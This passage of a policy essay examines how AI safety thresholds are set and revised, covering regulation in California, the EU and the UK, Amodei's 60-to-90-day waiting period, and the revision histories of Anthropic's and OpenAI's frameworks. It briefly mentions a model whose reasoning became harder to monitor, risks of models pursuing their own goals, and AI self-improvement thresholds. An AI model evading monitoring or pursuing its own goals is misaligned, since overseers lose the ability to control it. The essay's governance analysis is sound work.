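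This approach largely meets the condition that decision-makers publish their decisions, and it adds some enforcement. It does little to ensure that the reasons are good, and it gives patients no way to appeal against a threshold. It may also reward vague promises, since a company that commits to less is less likely to break its commitments. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another for real use. He also asks who would decide whether a company's risk report was good enough.

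The EU gives its regulator more power over companies, but leaves companies considerable freedom in setting thresholds. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Most companies show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Martino Lena notes that the code asks companies to justify how they decide which risks are acceptable, but leaves them room to judge what counts as an adequate justification. It is therefore easier for an inspector to check whether a company kept to its threshold than whether the threshold was a good one.

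Standards bodies may fill in some of the details. European committees are writing technical standards for the AI Act, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal duties. Engineers from industry do much of the work, which brings in expertise but also the conflicts of interest that worried the survey's respondents. Standards bodies also usually sell their standards, which limits access. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest required free access to some standards that support EU law. Some standards contain no limit. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

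The US federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to those taken by Anthropic, the company he runs, which has let outside evaluators work inside it. Such evaluators could check whether a company keeps to its thresholds, but someone would still have to decide how much risk the thresholds may allow.

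British regulators have less power. The Joint Committee on Human Rights reports in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that regulators can't test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, and that AISI has no statutory powers. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee proposed a new system in *Guardrails for Growth*. The committee found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. It also listed the lack of defined risk thresholds among ten weaknesses in UK safeguards.

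Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. According to Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee also wants people to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and what right there is to challenge them. The plan comes close to meeting Daniels and Sabin's conditions. It also separates factual questions from disputed values better than the Californian system does, because the people who measure a model's hacking skill wouldn't decide how many attacks are tolerable. However, ministers can have conflicts of interest too, especially if they hope AI companies will invest in Britain. The committee also hasn't supplied the numbers for the limits.

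TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI called for democratically accountable standards and independent checks to replace a system in which leading developers largely decide their own rules. The article also notes that OpenAI could benefit, because rich companies can afford expensive tests more easily than new competitors can.

### Making developers' choices visible

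Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology changes so fast. She would instead have the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers make choices that depend on values. Developers would record what they chose at each point and why. The AI Office wouldn't tell them what to choose, but it could compare developers and challenge any whose choices stood out.

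One entry would be OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. Another would be its decision to release the model even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI relied mainly on the model being well aligned, and said it wouldn't accept any further loss of monitorability. Better measurements could show how much harder monitoring had become, but they couldn't determine how much loss was acceptable. Martino Lena's third example is outside access. Anthropic didn't let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, yet days later it committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

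For the ministry's test, the list could include leaving out ransom payments, using last year's models as a baseline and requiring 95% confidence. If four developers required 95% and a fifth required 80%, the AI Office would know whom to question. But if all five left out ransom payments, comparing them wouldn't reveal a problem. The AI Office itself would have to add that choice to the list, which requires judging which choices matter.

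The proposal would make contested premises much easier to find but wouldn't settle them. Developers would keep making the choices unless the AI Office used its other powers. The proposal is compatible with the Commons committee's plan because ministers who want to set limits need to know which decisions companies are currently making for them.

### A waiting period of 60 to 90 days

A recent proposal from a developer shows how hard it can be to find the reason for a threshold's value. Amodei's essay outlines a law, which would cover his own company, requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI improving itself, and limits on the pace of development more generally. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would have a qualified agency set capability thresholds and let it block models that exceed them unless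 safety had improved to match, but he suggests no values for the thresholds.

Amodei does give a figure for self-improvement. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next generation, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait only 14 days for now. Amodei argues that even a limited delay would stop a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. That justifies some delay, but the same argument would support 14 or 200 days. News reports of the proposal don't mention a reason for choosing 60 to 90.

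One could derive the length of a wait from its purpose. In his first essay, in September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that 14 days is far too short, and assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models remain before a critical point. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, roughly what Amodei wanted.

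But that sum assumes that research stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, assume instead that researchers carry on with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. In their model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. If the delay kept growing at that rate, gaining a year would take waits of about six months. This is a long extrapolation from a single model of a process that nobody has observed, so it's weak evidence for the six-month figure. Still, the length needed depends on how much research slows down when a company can't use its best model, so people who disagree about the length should argue about that.

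Extra time could also let evaluators test a new model properly, which might take 60 days, or let security staff protect it, which might take 90. Either would be a reason for a particular length of wait, and regulators could check the number of days by timing the work. An agency that could extend the wait would need to know which purpose the wait served, because one long enough for testing could still be much too short to gain a year.

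## Changing a threshold after models reach it

Developers and regulators have to set a threshold before models reach it, when they know least about what such models can do, so they will probably need to correct it. But by the time they know more, a developer has a finished model it wants to sell, which gives it a strong incentive to find the case for a looser threshold convincing. A decision to loosen the threshold may therefore reflect the developer's commercial interest rather than better evidence.

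A threshold change made from a bad motive can still be right, because the reason given for it may be true. Outsiders can rarely see motives, but they can see the old and new wording, the dates and the stated reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough of these to compare.

### Anthropic's thresholds from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, paired capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The research institute GovAI writes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because models at those levels were still several generations away.

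The first rewrite, in October 2024, downgraded a threshold for models that could copy and sustain themselves without human help. Reaching it used to require stronger safeguards, but would now only prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It no longer thought the level of skill it had first chosen called for ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic therefore had a relevant reason to replace the original threshold, which was a placeholder.

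Other changes in that rewrite are harder to judge, because they relaxed rules that Anthropic had just failed to meet in full. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, which the new policy extended to six months. The old policy also required tests designed to show that models were a factor of six below the danger level. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to show this, and the new policy dropped the figure.

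Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It said the three-month deadline had pushed staff to test often instead of improving the tests, and that nobody could calculate a reliable buffer. Both reasons are plausible, a three-day delay is trivial, and the company disclosed the lapses itself. But this record doesn't rule out that Anthropic dropped the rules simply because it couldn't keep them.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that month, and built filters to comply, which blocked dangerous chemical and biological content. It later said that when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it had acted as if the model had. The threshold therefore changed what the company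 did, even though nobody could say exactly when a model reached it.

The same month, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. It argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. That may be right, but the argument didn't rely on new evidence, so Anthropic could have made it before the safeguards were due.

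### What version 3.0 removed

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with version 3.0. The current policy has no entry-level threshold. The remaining threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or if the pace of AI progress doubles.

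The change removed few of Anthropic's obligations at the time, although it looks suspicious. The old threshold required the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals, and Anthropic had already promised to publish such reports for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

Version 3.0 also dropped a more important commitment, not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It replaces the old commitment with a public roadmap of safety goals, on which Anthropic grades itself, and with reports on its models' risks every three to six months.

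Anthropic still promises to delay development, if necessary, in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation people worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but does not commit to it.

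Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it released version 3.0. First, thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

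The third reason is a good one for not promising those safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't promise to pause without them, since any company can stop training models. For that, Anthropic relies on marginal risk, arguing that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It could have made the same argument in 2023, but it had since learned that thresholds hadn't produced the agreement about risk, or the government action, that it had hoped for.

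Anthropic also considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Openly weakening a commitment is better, because readers can see what the company gave up.

Anthropic dropped its cyber threshold with less explanation. In October 2024 it said that cyber operations "require significant investigation", according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Anterola and colleagues point out that version 3.0 dropped the category without resolving the question, and Anthropic gave no reason in its announcement of the new version. Less than two months later, its Mythos Preview model was completing AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The current policy, version 3.4, has four capability thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks.

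Critics objected mainly to the broken commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many people had relied on it when making important decisions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he reports that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included the abandoned promise to slow down or stop in a list of complaints about the company. Amodei answered with a list of choices Anthropic had made to its own disadvantage, such as putting strict filters on biology and delaying Mythos. His list is evidence that the company sometimes accepts disadvantages voluntarily, but a binding promise matters most when the company would rather not accept them.

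*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who helped METR develop such policies in 2023, defends the rewrite and describes the first goal of such policies as making developers work urgently on safeguards. By that standard, a difficult but achievable goal may do more good than a promise nobody can keep. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of getting better at finding ways around its own filters than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The deadline was January 2027, and the company met the goal in October. It had been moderately confident of success from the start, though, and a company that picks its own goals can avoid the ones it expects to miss.

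### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic has had to reword its remaining threshold for AI research twice since February. In April it clarified that "double the rate of progress" refers to the models' capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, if better algorithms and more computing together normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate means making two years' improvement in one, which is 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

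The July rewording, in version 3.4, addressed a subtler case. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research while a chip shortage halves it. Research then moves at its usual speed, though it would be half as fast without the tools. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count as reaching the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. That reason is relevant to the threshold's purpose, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach just as the company was getting close to it.

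Estimates of how close Anthropic is to the threshold differ. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's previous risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

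METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of two falls inside that range, so better arithmetic could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it.

On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the policy covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Including expectations is sensible when evidence arrives late, but outsiders can't check forecasts they haven't seen, and Anthropic withheld some of its own. Its co-founder Sam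 McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could help others speed up too, as ETV Bharat reports in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic probably didn't narrow the threshold in July to avoid ever reaching it, since it announced four months later that it had reached it. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which means a model that crosses this threshold. If the company's pace of progress has crossed the threshold but no particular model has, it is unclear whether the review requirement or either of the promises to delay applies. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. It was also considering another update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its models, according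 to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

At the end of November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed training its next model "by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment", in a post quoted by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The policy sets no fixed delay for the threshold, so Anthropic decided both to delay and for how long.

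### How OpenAI came to rate a model Critical

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated risks as low, medium, high or critical. The company would not release a model that scored above medium once its safeguards were in place, and would not develop one further if it still scored critical. The April 2025 version kept only two levels, High and Critical, and applied them to what a model could do before any safeguards. OpenAI could now release a model rated High if it judged that safeguards reduced the risk enough. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category and added a clause about adjusting requirements in response to rivals' releases.

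According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model counts as Critical for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of test results and experts' assessments. On 3 September, it released GPT-6 Astra and confirmed the Critical rating in its *Safety overview* (2026).

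OpenAI applied almost exactly the wording it had published 17 months earlier. It could easily have avoided the rating, because the wording doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected they must be. AISI has since said that its own tests support the rating. This is the clearest case so far of a developer keeping an inconvenient threshold unchanged.

The safeguards were less settled than the threshold. The April 2025 framework required safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, but it didn't specify them. Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified them. Unless OpenAI had done this before August, it had 27 days between the warning and the release to specify the safeguards and put them in place. The measures it took included stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model and monitoring, according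 to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

In 2023, OpenAI used "critical" for a model it would stop developing, but in 2026 it uses the word for a model it has released to the public. The two uses are consistent because only the 2023 version took safeguards into account, but a reader who doesn't know which version a rating comes from could easily misunderstand it.

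The cyber threshold in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework depends on how much harm a model adds, so the wording can stay the same for years while DeepMind's estimate of that harm changes. DeepMind therefore has less need to amend the threshold, but readers could not tell from a change log if its estimate had become more lenient.

### Telling learning from rationalisation

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening when a company publishes no change log. Where there is a log, five questions help:

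1. Did the developer learn something new, or did it only reconsider what it already knew?
2. Did it announce the change before it saw the result that the change affects?
3. Do its revisions ever make the rules stricter?
4. Did anyone outside the company approve the change?
5. Can readers still interpret old results under the new rule?

Anthropic's changes give mixed answers to the questions about evidence, timing and strictness.

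| Change | New evidence | Timing | Stricter in any way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer test interval, no fixed buffer (October 2024) | A year's experience | After Anthropic fell short of both rules | Yes, it added a threshold for AI research |
| Sophisticated insiders excluded (May 2025) | None given | The month the safeguards began | No |
| Commitment to pause removed (February 2026) | Some, about tests and governments | Before models reached the higher levels | Yes, regular risk reports |
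| Cyber category dropped (February 2026) | None given | Under two months before Mythos Preview's results | No |
| AI research threshold narrowed (July 2026) | None, a clarification | A week before a possible crossing | Only on disclosing redactions |

Dropping the cyber category is the hardest change to defend, because Anthropic gave no reason and put nothing in its place. Removing the commitment to pause had larger consequences but is easier to defend, since the company explained it and acted before the higher levels applied. OpenAI published its clause about rivals before using it, which counts in its favor, but the clause exists only to permit looser requirements.

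Anthropic did not need outside approval for any of its changes. Its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees are the closest thing to an independent check, but the policy gives them no veto over changes to it.

Both companies have done better at keeping old results up to date. Anthropic raised its February assessment of its models' risk from very low to low after discovering that its filters against biological weapons had been off on platforms used by contractors (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September, it ran GPT-6 Astra on the new versions and added the results to its published report on the model with a dated note, which lets readers compare Astra with later models (OpenAI, 2026).

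These five questions help outsiders decide how much explanation to demand, but they can't prove that a change was right or wrong. A company could pass all five and still set a dangerous threshold, or it could loosen a bad rule at a suspicious moment for a good reason.

### Rules for moving a threshold

The simplest safeguard is to publish every version with its date, the old wording and the reason for each change. Anthropic does most of this voluntarily. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year and publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. But Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate document, so these requirements may not cover the policy that contains its thresholds.

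Reviews should also follow a fixed schedule. Suppose the health ministry's limit of five break-ins is correct, but each review is imprecise and equally likely to recommend three, five or seven. If the ministry reviews the limit every year and adopts whatever the review recommends, the limit will average five. If it instead holds a review only after a developer complains about failing, and changes the limit only when the review recommends a higher one, there is a 70% chance that the limit will have risen to seven after three reviews, and it can never come down. Since each review is unbiased, the upward drift comes entirely from when the ministry holds reviews and which recommendations it adopts.

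A regulator can also freeze the rules for a model once its testing begins, so that any change applies only to later models. A developer whose model fails may still argue for a looser threshold, but it wouldn't apply to that model. An exception for tightening the threshold would make sense if testers discovered a serious danger that the old test had missed.

Loosening a threshold should require more evidence than tightening it. If the ministry requires safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%, it should tighten a limit when it sees just over a 1% chance that the models it now clears are dangerous, but loosen one only when it is at least 99% sure that the models it would newly clear are safe. It could tighten the limit immediately on its own authority, and loosen it only with new evidence and an outside panel's approval.

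If tightening the limit is always easier than loosening it, small scares will push it down for the same reason that complaints pushed it up, and useful models will stay off the market. The ministry could let an emergency tightening expire after six months unless the next scheduled review confirms it.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker rule for its roadmap, saying it will try not to make a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. The rule addresses the right temptation, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has complied.

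Finally, whoever changes a threshold can apply both the old and new versions to models they have already tested. If the ministry raised its limit from five break-ins to seven, it would have to report that a model with six break-ins, which it held back last year, would now pass. Hospitals could then ask what the ministry had learned about that model since.
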